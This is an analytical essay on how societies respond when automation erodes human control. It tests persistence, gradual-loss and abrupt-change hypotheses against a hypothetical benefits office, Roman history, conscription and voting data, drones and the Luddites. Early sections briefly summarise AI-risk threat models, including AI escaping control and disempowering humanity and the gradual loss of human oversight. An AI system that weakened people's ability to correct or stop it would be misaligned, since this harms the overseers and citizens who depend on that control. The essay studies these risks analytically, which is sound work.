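# How societies respond when automated systems reduce human control: historical models and their evidence

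## The question, the three hypotheses and what would count as evidence

When people automate work, they often hand over decisions along with it. Armies have automated parts of aiming and early warning, firms have automated weaving and trading, and public offices now automate some decisions about who gets money. These changes can leave people with less influence than they had. Scholars disagree about how societies then respond, and in 2025 and 2026 this disagreement became part of the debate about artificial intelligence (AI), which might take over much more.

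The persistence hypothesis is that existing institutions absorb automation and keep working much as before. The gradual-loss hypothesis is that institutions keep their outward form while people slowly lose the power to direct them or hold anyone to account. The abrupt-change hypothesis is that automation, or merely the expectation of it, sets off revolt, backlash or rapid reform that remakes institutions.

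These three hypotheses are one way to sort a scattered literature that often uses other labels. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) instead groups experts' views by what they expect advanced AI to do: give its first owner dominance over everyone else, escape control and end or permanently disempower humanity, or replace much human labour without overturning the economic and political order. The last of these, the "replacement doctrine", is the closest to the persistence hypothesis. The match is only loose, because the paper lists the diffusion of responsibility among the worries under this doctrine, and that worry fits better with gradual loss.

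### One office over thirty years

Imagine a regional office where sixty caseworkers decide claims for unemployment benefit. By law, a caseworker decides each claim, and a claimant who loses can appeal to a tribunal. The office buys software that reads a claim, scores it and drafts a decision, which a caseworker then signs or changes. The statute and the right of appeal stay the same.

If the persistence hypothesis is right, little changes. After one year, the caseworkers change perhaps one draft in ten, usually because they know something about the local job market that is missing from the data. After ten years, the office has thirty caseworkers, a small audit team samples the drafts, and the tribunal routinely demands reasons in plain language. After thirty years, the office is using its fourth supplier, and a minister can still lose her job over a bad enough run of errors.

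The gradual-loss hypothesis predicts the same first year. But by the tenth, each of the thirty remaining caseworkers has about four minutes per claim. They change one draft in three hundred, and anyone who changes more has to explain herself to a manager. By the thirtieth year, nobody in the building has ever decided a claim unaided. The caseworker still signs and the tribunal still sits, though it checks the drafts with its own software. When someone loses a home because of a wrong refusal, the caseworker blames the score, the manager blames the supplier, and the supplier blames the ministry's specification.

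Under the abrupt-change hypothesis, the break could come as early as the first year, if the caseworkers' union strikes before the software goes live. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) uses "social singularity" to mean a break that comes from people expecting a technological threshold, whether or not anyone ever reaches it. The break could also come in year six, after eight thousand wrong refusals, when crowds block the office doors and parliament rewrites the law within a month. At ten years the office works under the new law, which may ban automated refusals or abolish the caseworkers' jobs, since the hypothesis doesn't specify the direction of change. At thirty years the choices parliament made in that month still affect how the office works.

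An inspector who visited after one year could easily find the same office under all three hypotheses. After thirty years she could recognise the third from the statute book, but she would have to watch people work to tell persistence from gradual loss.

### Control, and who answers for it

She would be looking for the difference between formal and effective control. Formal control is the authority that law or rules give a person over a system. Effective control is a person's practical ability to understand, refuse, correct or stop what the system does. The caseworker in year thirty still has all her formal control, but whether she has any effective control depends on her time, her training, her access to the facts of the claim and what happens to her if she disagrees.

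*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how the two diverge across a whole economy. Systems first handle emails and administrative chores. Firms then give them larger decisions because holding back would put the firms at a disadvantage. People lose the skills they would need to take back control, and switching the systems off becomes more disruptive as livelihoods come to depend on them. Nobody decides to give up authority at any point in this process. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that each act of delegation can be reasonable even though together they weaken the institutions people use to challenge decisions or change objectives.

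The same paper distinguishes two quantities. *H* rates the influence people have at a given time, from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong effective influence). *Q* is the probability that people keep or regain meaningful agency once a hazardous process is under way, so 1 − *Q* is the probability that they lose it permanently. If caseworkers in an office sign everything the software produces, but a hundred retired colleagues could return next week, *H* is low and *Q* is fairly high. Thirty years later, those colleagues have died, so *Q* is lower even if *H* is unchanged. The paper sensibly does not require people to supervise every action or understand every component to have meaningful agency. A low rate of overruling the software therefore does not prove that people have lost control, because the software might be right.

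Accountability requires an identifiable person or body that must explain a decision and can be made to bear its consequences. A supplier that claimants can sue but that cannot explain why the score was low meets only the second condition. People can also remain accountable after losing effective control, as when a junior official is blamed for something she could not have prevented. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) gives a reason why software agents cannot be the accountable party. Human institutions rely on persistent identities and reputations, whereas an operator can copy, replace or reconfigure an agent. The paper concludes that accountability has to rest on identifiable human or organisational operators, with records of what the agents did and where the models came from.

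Much of the disagreement between the hypotheses is about the argument that rulers and firms heed people because they need them as soldiers, workers and taxpayers, and so will heed them less once machines do that work (the dependence argument). *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest recent version, as part of a case that AI could cause a slow and possibly irreversible loss of human influence. According to the paper, people visibly influence states and markets through elections and consumer choice, but the need for their labour and cooperation may give them more influence. A defender of persistence has to reply that institutions such as courts and parliaments can outlast the need that produced them and keep constraining the powerful, which is a claim about history as well as AI.

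### How institutions change: junctures and slow change

Two ideas from political science help to state the hypotheses more exactly. Both come from the study of institutions, which are the relatively lasting rules, norms and procedures that structure behaviour.

The first is the critical juncture. Many historical accounts assume long periods of stability, in which earlier choices make it harder to change course later (path dependence), broken by brief phases in which much larger change is possible. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) defines such a phase as a relatively short time when economic, cultural and organisational influences constrain politics less than usual, so powerful actors have more options and their choices matter more. *Critical Junctures*, a later survey by Capoccia, explains that "short" is relative to the period those choices shape. A juncture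 also belongs to a particular institution, so a benefits office may face one in a year when the rest of the state is calm, and may come through a revolution unchanged.

Capoccia's example is the British Reform Act of 1832, drawing on Thomas Ertman's work. Demand for parliamentary reform had existed since the middle of the eighteenth century, rising in hard times and falling during wars and booms. Ertman attributes the timing of reform to decisions that a few politicians, including Peel and Wellington, made between 1827 and 1835. Other historians see a long build-up of pressure instead. If Ertman is right, grievance about automation will not be enough to predict whether or when a break will come.

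Definitions of a critical juncture differ on whether change must occur, and this affects the scoring. Collier and Collier, in *Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies* (1991), define critical junctures as periods of significant change. Capoccia and Kelemen don't require change, so they also count "near misses", in which actors seriously considered a change and narrowly rejected it. Suppose the minister in year six comes within one cabinet vote of scrapping the software. This is at least as good evidence that the office was open to sudden change as it is evidence of persistence, but an observer who looks only at outcomes will record it as persistence.

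The other idea is that slow change comes in several kinds. Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, distinguish four:

- Displacement: new rules replace old ones, as when market institutions in China and Cuba draw people away from state-run ones.
- Layering: new rules arrive on top of or beside the old, as when a school system built on neighbourhood schools adds vouchers.
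- Drift: the rules stay the same but their effect changes because circumstances do, as when Japan's ruling party declined to move Diet seats to the growing cities.
- Conversion: the rules stay the same but people put them to new uses, as when the YMCA moved from a religious mission to a broader community one.

In Mahoney and Thelen's model, the kind of change depends on whether defenders of the existing arrangement can block change and how much discretion officials have in applying the rules. Where discretion is low, strong defenders lead to layering and weak ones to displacement. Where it is high, strong defenders lead to drift and weak ones to conversion. Mahoney and Thelen use unemployment benefit as an example of discretion, since someone has to decide what "actively seeking work" means in a given case. The imaginary office therefore has high discretion, and its most likely paths are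 drift and conversion, neither of which changes the statute. Drift would occur if the software's effects shifted with the labour market and nobody updated the rules. Conversion would occur if a ministry used the scoring to redefine who counts as seeking work.

Drift and conversion describe the mechanics of gradual loss quite well, but slow change does not always mean loss. Mahoney and Thelen also retell the history of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which Congress created in 1964 with deliberately weak powers. Officials and civil rights groups brought cases, courts read the law broadly, and the result was one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. The gap between the rule and its enforcement let people gain influence over employers. To support the gradual-loss hypothesis, a case must show both slow change and falling effective control or accountability.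 Displacement can be slow or sudden, and the abrupt-change hypothesis predicts the sudden kind.

### What each hypothesis predicts

| What to observe | Persistence hypothesis | Gradual-loss hypothesis | Abrupt-change hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The formal rules | Much the same, with small additions for the new tools | Much the same, perhaps with more safeguards on paper | New laws or new bodies replace the old ones |
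| Who can overrule a machine | The same officials as before, who do so when they see a reason | The same officials on paper; few have the time, knowledge or standing to do it | Whoever the new settlement names, which may be no one |
| Who is punished for errors | An identifiable official, firm or minister | No one, or a junior person who could not have prevented the error | Ministers, owners or suppliers, in public and within a short time |
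| How fast the rules change | At the usual pace of amendment | Slowly on paper, faster in daily practice | Hardly at all for years, then a great deal in months or a few years |

The middle two rows matter most, and they are the hardest to fill in from archives. Archives contain statutes but few records of how long a clerk spent on a file or how often a supervisor reversed her decisions.

Defenders of each hypothesis can also explain away contrary evidence. Mahoney and Thelen observe that persistence of some kind is nearly part of the definition of an institution, so anyone looking for persistence will find it. The persistence hypothesis becomes testable only when it includes the claim that officials still overrule the system and answer for errors. Defenders of the gradual-loss hypothesis can read both an intact procedure and a missing one as signs of hollowing out. That hypothesis needs a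 measured decline, and it should count as wrong about an office whose staff could take the work back within a week and sometimes do. Defenders of the abrupt-change hypothesis can always say after a quiet decade that the break is still to come. Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual path for an extended period before sudden unrest interrupts them, and he offers no date. That may be realistic, but it means only completed cases can count against his view.

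### Why historical analogy is weak evidence

There are few cases, and writers choose them knowing how they ended. Jedlička cites the English machine-breakers of 1811 and 1812 to show that disruptive technology provokes organised resistance. They are remembered because they resisted, and a trade that accepted new machines peacefully is much less likely to be cited. There is also an opposite bias, because surviving institutions are overrepresented among those available for study today. Jedlička warns against this survivorship bias, noting that societies have often corrected course in the past but that nothing guarantees they will again. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of one much-used comparison, collects similar complaints from other scholars that history supplies no direct counterfactuals, that there is sometimes only one case, and that the record itself may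 be slanted. Capoccia's near misses partly remedy these problems by adding cases in which change was possible but did not happen.

Which hypothesis a case supports also depends on the period studied, sometimes almost entirely. Mahoney and Thelen point out that gradual change often becomes visible only over a longer period than scholars usually examine. Their opening example is the British House of Lords, which the Labour Party, founded in 1900, wanted to abolish. A study of 1900 to 1910 would show persistence, while one focused on 1911, when a Liberal government cut the chamber's powers, might show a break. A study of the whole century would show slow transformation. After the cut of 1911, the chamber gained life peers from 1958, the number of hereditary peers fell drastically around 2000, and by the end of the period the chamber had a reputation for defending civil liberties.

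AI poses a further difficulty. Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier machines either made people more efficient or took over narrow tasks such as weaving, washing clothes or doing arithmetic. Using a calculator still required someone who knew what to calculate. AI, they think, may compete with people across nearly all cognitive work. If so, no past case is a close match, because in every one the economy and the state still ran on human labour. This would weaken the case for persistence, but it would also make the successful revolts of the past no safer a guide than the institutions that survived, since striking workers won reforms partly because employers needed them back. The premise is a forecast, however, and a supporter of the replacement doctrine can reject it, at least in its strong form. It also matters less for a single office than for a whole society. Benefits software takes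 over one kind of judgement in one place, so older cases of clerks and machines may be fairly close matches.

The cases can still be useful. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defends historical comparison as a way to find patterns that may carry over, while granting that no two episodes of technological change are entirely parallel. The review of the nuclear analogy finds that comparisons can be useful even where the domains differ, because they provide concepts and warnings about past mistakes, and widen the range of policies people are willing to consider. But a handful of hand-picked cases cannot show how often an outcome occurs, so they cannot establish that societies usually adapt or usually revolt.

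They can show whether a mechanism operated, for instance whether rulers granted rights when they needed soldiers and withdrew them when they did not. Capoccia and Kelemen's method for junctures requires the historian to establish who the decision-makers were, which options they actually had at the time, how close they came to choosing differently, and what would probably have followed. For the benefits office, that means finding out who could have cancelled the contract in year two, whether they nearly did, and whether enough of the remaining caseworkers knew how to do the job without the system.

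## Armies and political rights, from Rome to the end of conscription

The dependence argument began as a claim about soldiers. If rulers heed people because they need them, the effect should be clearest in war, when a ruler who cannot raise an army may lose everything. Political rights should then grow when states need many soldiers and shrink when they need few. Weapons and transport have changed that need several times, so history allows some tests of the argument, although most are rougher than the people who cite them suggest.

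### From Aristotle to Tilly

In the *Politics*, Aristotle linked political power to military importance. He wrote that after the Greek cities removed their kings, power passed to the cavalry, because horsemen decided battles and undisciplined infantry was useless. As cities grew and heavy infantry became more effective, more men gained a share in government. Stokes-Avery, in *Sacrifice, Citizenship, and Democratic Power*, treats this passage as the basis of the later tradition. The passage also contains a rival explanation. Aristotle adds that the early cities were small and had no large middle class, so the common people were too few and too badly organised to resist being governed. If the middle class grew at the same time as the infantry, those men might have gained a share of power through wealth and numbers, whatever weapons they carried. Nearly every later case has the same problem,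 since large armies have tended to appear alongside towns, schools and industry.

The German historian Otto Hintze argued in 1906 that all states began as military organisations, and that people who carry out public duties acquire public rights "in the long run". Max Weber called the basis of democratisation "everywhere purely military". He argued that cities that needed disciplined infantry had to arm men outside the aristocracy, who then gained political power. Athenians who could not afford armour rowed in the fleet, and Weber thought this gave even the poor political influence.

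Hintze's claim is hard to refute because he qualified it with "in the long run." Prussia made military service nearly universal in 1813. From 1849 it elected its lower house by sorting voters into three classes according to the taxes they paid. Each class chose the same number of electors, so a few rich men chose as many as the mass of the poor. Prussia kept this system until 1918, about a century after it widened military service, and even a delay that long is consistent with Hintze's claim.

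Charles Tilly, an American sociologist, proposed a mechanism that historians can check more easily. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), he starts with rulers who need men, food and money to fight wars. Their subjects want to keep these, so they hide, riot or rebel. Rulers can crush resistance, but this is expensive and they will need the same people again next year, so they often bargain. Many such bargains produced assemblies, legal protections and eventually pensions and votes, though hardly anyone planned the result. The mechanism also implies that a ruler who gets weapons or money from abroad will bargain with the foreign supplier instead of his own subjects.

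Latin America fits this reasonably well. Stokes-Avery reports the sociologist Miguel Centeno's finding that nineteenth-century states there mobilised few of their people, partly because elites feared what armed people might do. These states often hired foreign mercenaries and used their armies to control the population at home. But some states demanded enormous sacrifices from their people and gave them little power in return, as the Soviet Union did in the Second World War. Stokes-Avery therefore limits the claim to regimes that already have at least minimal democratic institutions. This is reasonable, but the claim then no longer explains where democracy came from. Military need can only help explain why a partly democratic state becomes more democratic.

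### Counting the soldiers

Stanislav Andreski, a Polish-British sociologist, gave the argument something to measure. His military participation ratio is the share of a population that serves in or directly supports its armed forces:

military participation ratio = people used for military purposes ÷ total population

In 1945 the United States had about 12.1 million people in uniform, or 8.6 per cent of its population of about 140 million. Today it has about 1.3 million people on active duty, or 0.4 per cent of about 340 million. Neither percentage includes civilians who support the forces directly, and counting them would raise the 1945 figure in particular.

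A state can have conscription and still have a very low ratio of soldiers to population. According to *Drafting restraint* (Margulies 2024), each new cohort of Danish conscripts enlarged a regular army of about 8,400 soldiers by about half. The total was roughly 12,600, or 0.2 per cent of a population of 5.8 million, and Denmark drafted only 6.5 per cent of the men in each age group. A Danish government could therefore keep its army even if it lost the goodwill of most young men. A dataset that records only whether a country has a draft would put Denmark in the same category as a state that sends every young man to the front.

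Andreski thought the outcome depended not only on the ratio but also on how cohesive the army was and how strictly it subordinated its members. He expected democratic outcomes mainly where participation was high and both cohesion and subordination were low. He also considered who paid for the weapons. A large army of men who bring their own equipment tends to level a society, whereas a large army that the state equips and pays can make it more unequal, because rulers who buy the weapons can also lock them up.

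### The stirrup

Lynn White's *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962) is the best-known attempt to derive a whole social order from one piece of military equipment. White argued that the stirrup reached the Franks, who ruled much of western Europe, in the early eighth century. A rider with stirrups could hold a lance tightly under his arm and strike with the weight of the charging horse. In White's account, the Frankish ruler Charles Martel saw the advantage, seized church land and granted it to followers who would fight on horseback in return. White estimated that one man's equipment cost about as much as twenty oxen, so only someone with the income of an estate could afford to serve. He concluded that feudalism, the rule of landed warriors over the peasants who fed them, grew out of the cost of fighting this way.

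Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton attacked the thesis in 1963, in a review titled "Technical Determinism". They objected that White had built a long chain of inferences on thin evidence about when the stirrup arrived and what it did. They also denied that a device could by itself explain a social order. Bernard Bachrach later argued that Charles Martel's campaigns depended mainly on infantry and sieges, which would remove the motive for the land grants. White had partly anticipated the charge of determinism, writing that a new device "merely opens a door; it does not compel one to enter". But this concession weakens his thesis. The English also had stirrups but fought on foot at Hastings in 1066, so something other than the stirrup must explain why the Franks took up mounted combat and the English didn't.

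These objections still allow a more modest claim, that when weapons are expensive, the people who can pay for them have an advantage over those who can't and will probably use it. The reverse, that cheaper weapons give ordinary people more power, has weaker support. Pikemen, archers and guns had broken the dominance of mounted knights by about 1500. The Swiss cantons, famous for their pike infantry, governed themselves, but monarchies grew stronger across much of the continent over the next two centuries. Cheap infantry apparently helped whoever could organise and pay it, which in most places was a king.

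### Rome

*The Gradual Disempowerment of the Roman Empire* (Gupta, 2026) examines how Romans delegated cognitive, political and military tasks, to consider how people might hand over reasoning, decisions and finally agency to AI. Romans delegated cognitive tasks largely to Greeks, many of them enslaved, who worked as doctors, tutors, secretaries, accountants and architects. The emperor Marcus Aurelius wrote even his private notes in Greek.

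Gupta thinks that this arrangement worked well for the Romans. Latins kept control of law, the army, the magistracies and the Senate, and Greeks who became too powerful lost their lives. His examples include Narcissus and Pallas, two freed slaves who grew very rich as administrators under the emperor Claudius. Later emperors gave such posts to Romans of the equestrian class, who had careers and reputations to lose. The harm came centuries later, when people in the Latin West forgot Greek and lost contact with those who knew it. Medieval scribes skipped the Greek passages in the texts they copied, and scholars had to recover much of ancient learning through Byzantium and through Arabic. Gupta concludes that delegating thought is safe as long as you can still read the work and redo it yourself.

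The lesson is sensible, but Gupta oversimplifies some of the history. He lists Cassius Dio among the Greeks who wrote Rome's history for it, yet Dio was also a senator and twice consul. By his time, around AD 200, Greek-speaking easterners sat in the Senate, and Ulpian, one of the greatest Roman jurists, came from Tyre. Latin remained the language of law, but not everyone who ran the legal system was Latin. The fall of the freedmen Narcissus and Pallas is also weak evidence of Roman control. Claudius employed both men and removed neither. Narcissus died at the start of the next reign after losing a palace struggle, and Nero had Pallas killed some years later. Whether delegation "worked for the Romans" therefore depends on which Romans are meant, since an emperor and his family could still get rid of a servant who had become too powerful, but an ordinary citizen could not.

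Roman citizens lost far more political power when their own offices changed than they lost to Greek secretaries. Under the Republic they elected the magistrates and voted on laws. One of their main assemblies voted in units derived from the army, with more weight for men who could afford better arms. Augustus, who won the civil wars and ruled from 27 BC, kept all the offices, but he took command of the provinces where most of the legions were stationed and held the powers of a tribune without being one. In AD 14 his successor Tiberius moved the election of magistrates from the assemblies to the Senate. Rome went on appointing consuls until AD 541, more than five hundred years after they had stopped directing the state.

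Historians disagree about how much the republican institutions still mattered under the emperors. *Resource Depletion and the End of Empires IV* treats Augustus's reforms as camouflage for a move to autocracy. Bang (2021), in *The Roman Empire*, writes that the emperors had to preserve these institutions in "reconfigured" form, and that tradition obliged them to stay in dialogue with the senatorial class. The two views are compatible if senators and ordinary citizens are considered separately. Senators kept commands, governorships and some ability to bargain, while ordinary citizens kept their legal status but lost their votes.

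Rome's move to a professional army fits the dependence argument only superficially, because the Republic had already collapsed. Augustus replaced citizen levies with long-serving professionals, perhaps 300,000 in an empire of about 50 million, a participation ratio of 0.6 per cent. By the second century few legionaries came from Italy. But the Republic collapsed in the 40s and 30s BC, when rival generals had more Italian citizens under arms than at almost any earlier time. Those soldiers relied on their own commander for pay and land, and they fought for him against the institutions in which they could vote. Andreski's conditions describe the collapse better than the participation ratio alone does, because participation was very high but gave power to the commanders who paid the soldiers.

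Afterwards, soldiers kept their political influence. When conspirators murdered Caligula in AD 41, senators discussed restoring the Republic while the imperial guard proclaimed Claudius emperor. Provincials could still gain citizenship by serving in the army, and *Diocletian Hammer of the Aristocracy* describes how non-citizens in the auxiliary units received it after twenty-five years. The emperor Caracalla ended that incentive in 212 by giving citizenship to almost all free inhabitants of the empire. According to *Resource Depletion and the End of Empires IV*, he wanted more people to tax. By then the legal privileges of citizens had probably eroded, and votes for magistrates in the popular assemblies had had no effect for two centuries. The state therefore granted citizenship most widely when citizenship was worth least, which shows that formal rights should not be counted as political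 influence.

Rome is thus the clearest early example of the outcome that the gradual-loss hypothesis describes, but the loss was not very gradual. Civil war and one man's victory caused most of it within a generation, although the offices survived long afterward.

### Railways, missiles and the size of armies

Modern data allow better tests than single cases do. The dependence argument holds only if technology changes how many soldiers states want, and if wanting soldiers leads states to grant rights. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, test the first condition. They collected army sizes and mobilisation levels (the army as a share of the population, excluding reserves and colonial troops) for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They analysed the 443 cases in which one of these powers was at war in a given year.

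| Century | Average army in war years | Average share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

Armies grew in every century, but until the twentieth they grew roughly in step with populations. Onorato and colleagues attribute this to logistics. Soldiers could walk to a battle, but their food and ammunition had to be carried, and an army that lived off the land starved once it had eaten everything nearby. Railways removed this limit. Much later, missiles and guided weapons let states destroy targets from far away, which made massing troops less useful and more dangerous.

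To check this, the three researchers compared each country with itself before and after three dates: 1789, the start of the French Revolution; 1859, when France first used railways on a large scale in war; and 1970, when effective cruise missiles arrived. They found no significant change after 1789. After 1859, wartime armies were about two million men larger on average, and the mobilised share of the population rose by 2.1 percentage points. After 1970, the share fell by 2.0 points, returning to about its level before railways. When the researchers controlled for the length of each country's railways and whether it had cruise missiles, the changes at 1859 and 1970 mostly shrank or disappeared. Each extra thousand kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more wartime troops, or 32,000 to 35,000 with controls for population, wealth, literacy and democracy.

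A state that plans a big war might also build more railways, which would produce the same correlation. Against this, the study cites Dan Bogart, who found that governments expecting conflict tended to nationalise railways but did not then lay more track. The study has no comparable evidence for missiles, and it covers few great-power wars after 1970. Its results also change when both world wars are left out, which is a serious limit because those wars make up most of what people mean by the era of the mass army. Eloranta and Hoffman, in *Cliometric Approaches to War*, still describe the French Revolutionary and Napoleonic wars as changing the nature of warfare. They may be right about how states fought and motivated their soldiers, even if the mobilised share of the population did not rise sharply.

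The timing of conscription supports the technological account fairly well. Many states had drafts long before 1789, but usually let men with money buy their way out. Apart from Prussia and a brief French experiment in 1793 and 1794, conscription without buyouts spread only after the railway: Austria in 1868, Russia in 1874, France in 1905, Britain in 1916. From then on, states needed the sons of the middle classes as well as the poor.

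### Did conscripts get the vote?

Four political scientists at Lund University tested the second link. They gave two reasons why conscription might bring rights. Governments might grant the vote as a fair return for compulsory service. If so, the vote should come during wars, when service is most dangerous, and go to the men who serve. Or governments might fear large numbers of armed men. In that case, reform should come just after wars, when soldiers return home, and include wider changes such as ending royal control over who governs.

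The researchers took every country and year from the early nineteenth century onwards in which some adult men still lacked the vote, 1,371 cases in all. In 47 of them the state extended the vote to further classes of men, starting with Portugal in 1834 and ending with Brazil in 1985. Conscription alone made no significant difference. After controls for income, growth, urbanisation, rural inequality and dependence on oil and minerals, the estimated chance of an extension in a given year was:

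| | In peacetime | In wartime |
|---|---|---|
| Without conscription | about 1.5% | about 1.5% |
| With conscription | 2.3% | 11.9% |

Only the last figure differs significantly from the others. Conscription had no such effect on votes for women, which is what one would expect if states granted the vote in return for military service, since they hardly ever drafted women. It also didn't make a transition to democracy more likely during wars or just after them. These results fit a specific exchange of military service for the vote much better than concessions made out of a general fear of armed men.

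Military service could bring only limited political rights, as it did in the German Empire. The empire required all men to serve, and in 1871, straight after the war with France, it gave all men over twenty-five the vote for its parliament. But that parliament could not dismiss the chancellor, and Prussia still divided voters into three tax classes when electing its state parliament. The North German Confederation, the empire's predecessor, had also elected its parliament by equal male suffrage in 1867, before the war with France. That election came a year after another war, so the case still supports a link between war and voting rights, though less clearly.

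Canada in 1917 is a more direct example. The government needed conscripts but conscription was unpopular, so parliament gave the vote to everyone serving in the forces, including nurses and soldiers under twenty-one. In the same year it took the vote away from many naturalised citizens born in enemy countries, whom the government distrusted.

With only 47 extensions in about a century and a half, the wartime estimate must rest on a modest number of events, and wars bring many changes besides casualties. Even if the estimate is correct, it leaves most of the history of the vote unexplained. Britain extended the franchise in 1867 and 1884 without conscription, and fear of revolt may explain some extensions better than military need does. Norway gave almost all men the vote in 1898 and women in 1913, after almost a century without a war. New Zealand enfranchised women in 1893. Women's war work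 did help win them the vote in Britain in 1918, as defenders of the dependence argument point out, but French women filled the munitions factories in the same war and the French Senate still rejected women's suffrage in 1922. Switzerland drafted its men throughout this period but did not give women the vote until 1971.

Racial progress in the United States had a similar mixture of causes. Philip Klinkner and Rogers Smith, whom Stokes-Avery cites, argue that Black Americans have made progress only when three things coincided: a large war that needed them as soldiers, an enemy against whom the country had to invoke its founding ideals, and a protest movement that pressed leaders to live up to those ideals. If so, the need for soldiers gave Black Americans leverage, but they still had to organize to use it.

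### After the draft

Britain stopped drafting men in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and many European states followed after the Cold War. Governments mostly did not restrict voting rights afterward, though they should have begun to if they had respected those rights because they needed mass armies. In the United States, the voting age had been lowered to eighteen in 1971, after a campaign with the slogan "old enough to fight, old enough to vote", and eighteen-year-olds kept the vote when the draft ended.

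The Lund researchers ran a more systematic version of this test. They compared democracies with and without conscription and found no relationship between conscription and either collapse into authoritarian rule or military coups. Costa Rica went further than any of the states that ended the draft by abolishing its army after a civil war in 1948. It gave women the vote the following year and has remained a democracy since, with a participation ratio of practically zero.

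Voting rights survived the end of the draft, which is strong evidence against the claim that people keep political rights only as long as the state needs them as soldiers. It doesn't refute the broader dependence argument, because the same states still needed people for other things. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of US federal revenue, and a government that lost the cooperation of its workers would soon lose the money for its professional army too. Educated workers probably became more necessary as the need for soldiers declined. The persistence hypothesis explains the same facts without relying on the state's need for workers, by holding that voting rights outlasted the need for soldiers. The end of the draft cannot decide between these explanations, because no rich democracy has yet stopped needing workers as well as soldiers.

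The end of conscription may also have contributed to lower taxes on the rich. Onorato and colleagues note that the mass wars of the twentieth century coincided with steeper taxes on high incomes and a fall in the share of income going to the richest. The top US income tax rate was 94 per cent at the end of the Second World War, 70 per cent when the draft ended and 28 per cent in 1988. This decline fits the dependence argument but is only suggestive evidence for it, because the rate had already come down to 70 per cent in the 1960s, with the draft still in force, and inflation, foreign competition and new economic ideas also pushed taxes down.

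The end of conscription may also have weakened voters' control over war. Stokes-Avery argues that the US government could fight its wars after 2001 with so little resistance, at least for the first few years, because it asked so little of most citizens. On this account, voters kept formal control over the people who start wars but lost some effective control. Margulies tested the assumption that conscription restrains leaders, using data on 177 states between 1816 and 2011. He found that states with conscription were not more reluctant to start conflicts abroad, and where he found an association, they were more often the ones starting them. He also found that armies have rarely been large enough for the method of recruitment to restrain leaders.

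Part of the reason may be that drafts reached fewer people than is commonly thought. Only about a fifth of the roughly 11 million draft-age Americans who served during the Vietnam War were draftees, and more than 57 per cent of eligible men legally avoided service. Black men were less likely to get deferments. The well-connected had mostly avoided the draft already, so ending it changed less for the people politicians listened to most.

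### Drones and the last soldier

Some writers expect automated weapons to break what remains of the link between soldier and citizen. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a forum post that drew a long debate, argues that military strength will come increasingly from good information and mass-produced smart weapons. A state could then field a strong military without popular support. Robot soldiers might follow orders that human soldiers would refuse, surveillance would make dissenters easy to find, and control over automated infrastructure would matter more than taxes on a broad base of workers. The last change is the most important because it would remove the state's dependence on workers' taxes, which seems to have preserved rights after the draft ended.

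Critics replied that winning battles is different from governing a population. Insurgents with rifles have repeatedly made occupation unsustainable for much stronger armies, and a modern economy produces little if its people won't cooperate. A defender of the post answered that a ruler with robots might want only the mines and factories, and could do without the people. The critic responded that no practical number of robots could protect those mines against a truly hostile population unless the ruler was willing to kill or expel nearly everyone nearby. By then the two sides largely shared a model but disagreed about how much violence a ruler would accept and how many people would still be needed to produce robots.

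Another commenter doubted that drones favour rulers. If the decisive fighter is a skilled young engineer with a cheap drone, states will have to keep a large class of such people loyal, much as Athens had to keep its heavy infantry loyal. If it is the head of a company with a very expensive AI model, states might need the loyalty of only a few hundred people. The evidence so far suggests that states still depend on large numbers of people to fight. Drones dominate much of the fighting in Ukraine, yet in 2024 Ukraine had to lower its conscription age from twenty-seven to twenty-five because it was short of men. Sweden, which had stopped drafting people in 2010, started again in 2018. However, current weapons still need crews, mechanics and soldiers to hold ground, so these cases are weak evidence about weapons that would not.

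The claim about refusal is also somewhat doubtful, because it assumes that human soldiers reliably refuse. French conscripts disobeyed their officers and helped to defeat the generals who rebelled against Charles de Gaulle. But conscripts helped to carry out the 1973 coup in Chile, and the Lund researchers' finding on coups suggests that the French case was the exception. Replacing soldiers with machines would remove a safeguard that has worked only some of the time, although it might be the only one left in a particular crisis.

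## Machine-breaking, reform and new institutions, 1811 to 1914

The dependence argument applies to civilian workers as well as soldiers. Between 1811 and 1914, machines took over the work of several trades in Britain and the United States, and people responded by breaking the machines, rioting, petitioning, suing and pressing for inspectors. Economists and historians have measured some of these episodes unusually well.

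### The Luddites

In March 1811, framework knitters in Nottinghamshire began breaking into workshops and smashing the frames that they and their neighbours used to knit stockings. They signed letters in the name of Ned Ludd, who probably never existed. The stocking frame was more than two hundred years old by then, and the knitters objected to how hosiers were using it. The hosiers, who rented out the frames and bought the stockings, had cut rates, taken on people who had not served an apprenticeship, and sold cheap stockings, cut from wide cloth, that soon came apart at the seams. The knitters often spared the frames of hosiers who paid the full rate, and the historian Eric Hobsbawm called this use of machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot".

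In Yorkshire, the croppers, skilled men who finished woollen cloth by raising and shearing its surface, objected to the machines themselves. They attacked the gig mills and shearing frames that did the same job with far fewer people. In Lancashire, crowds attacked factories that used steam looms one spring when food prices were high.

The government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the disturbed counties, and in 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. After trials at York in January 1813, the authorities hanged seventeen men, three for murdering a mill owner and the rest for attacking a mill or stealing arms and money. The knitters also petitioned for a bill to regulate their trade. The Commons passed a weakened version, but the Lords rejected it.

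Some hosiers raised their rates for a time, but the croppers lost completely. Contemporary figures in E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* show that Yorkshire had 5 gig mills in 1806 and 72 in 1817, by which time about a third of the county's 3,378 shearmen had no work and many others had only part-time work. Economists later called the fear that machines destroy jobs overall the "Luddite fallacy", but a trade can disappear while total employment grows. David Ricardo also thought that replacing labour with machinery often injured the labouring class, as Jacobs (2026) recounts in *What is Work For?*.

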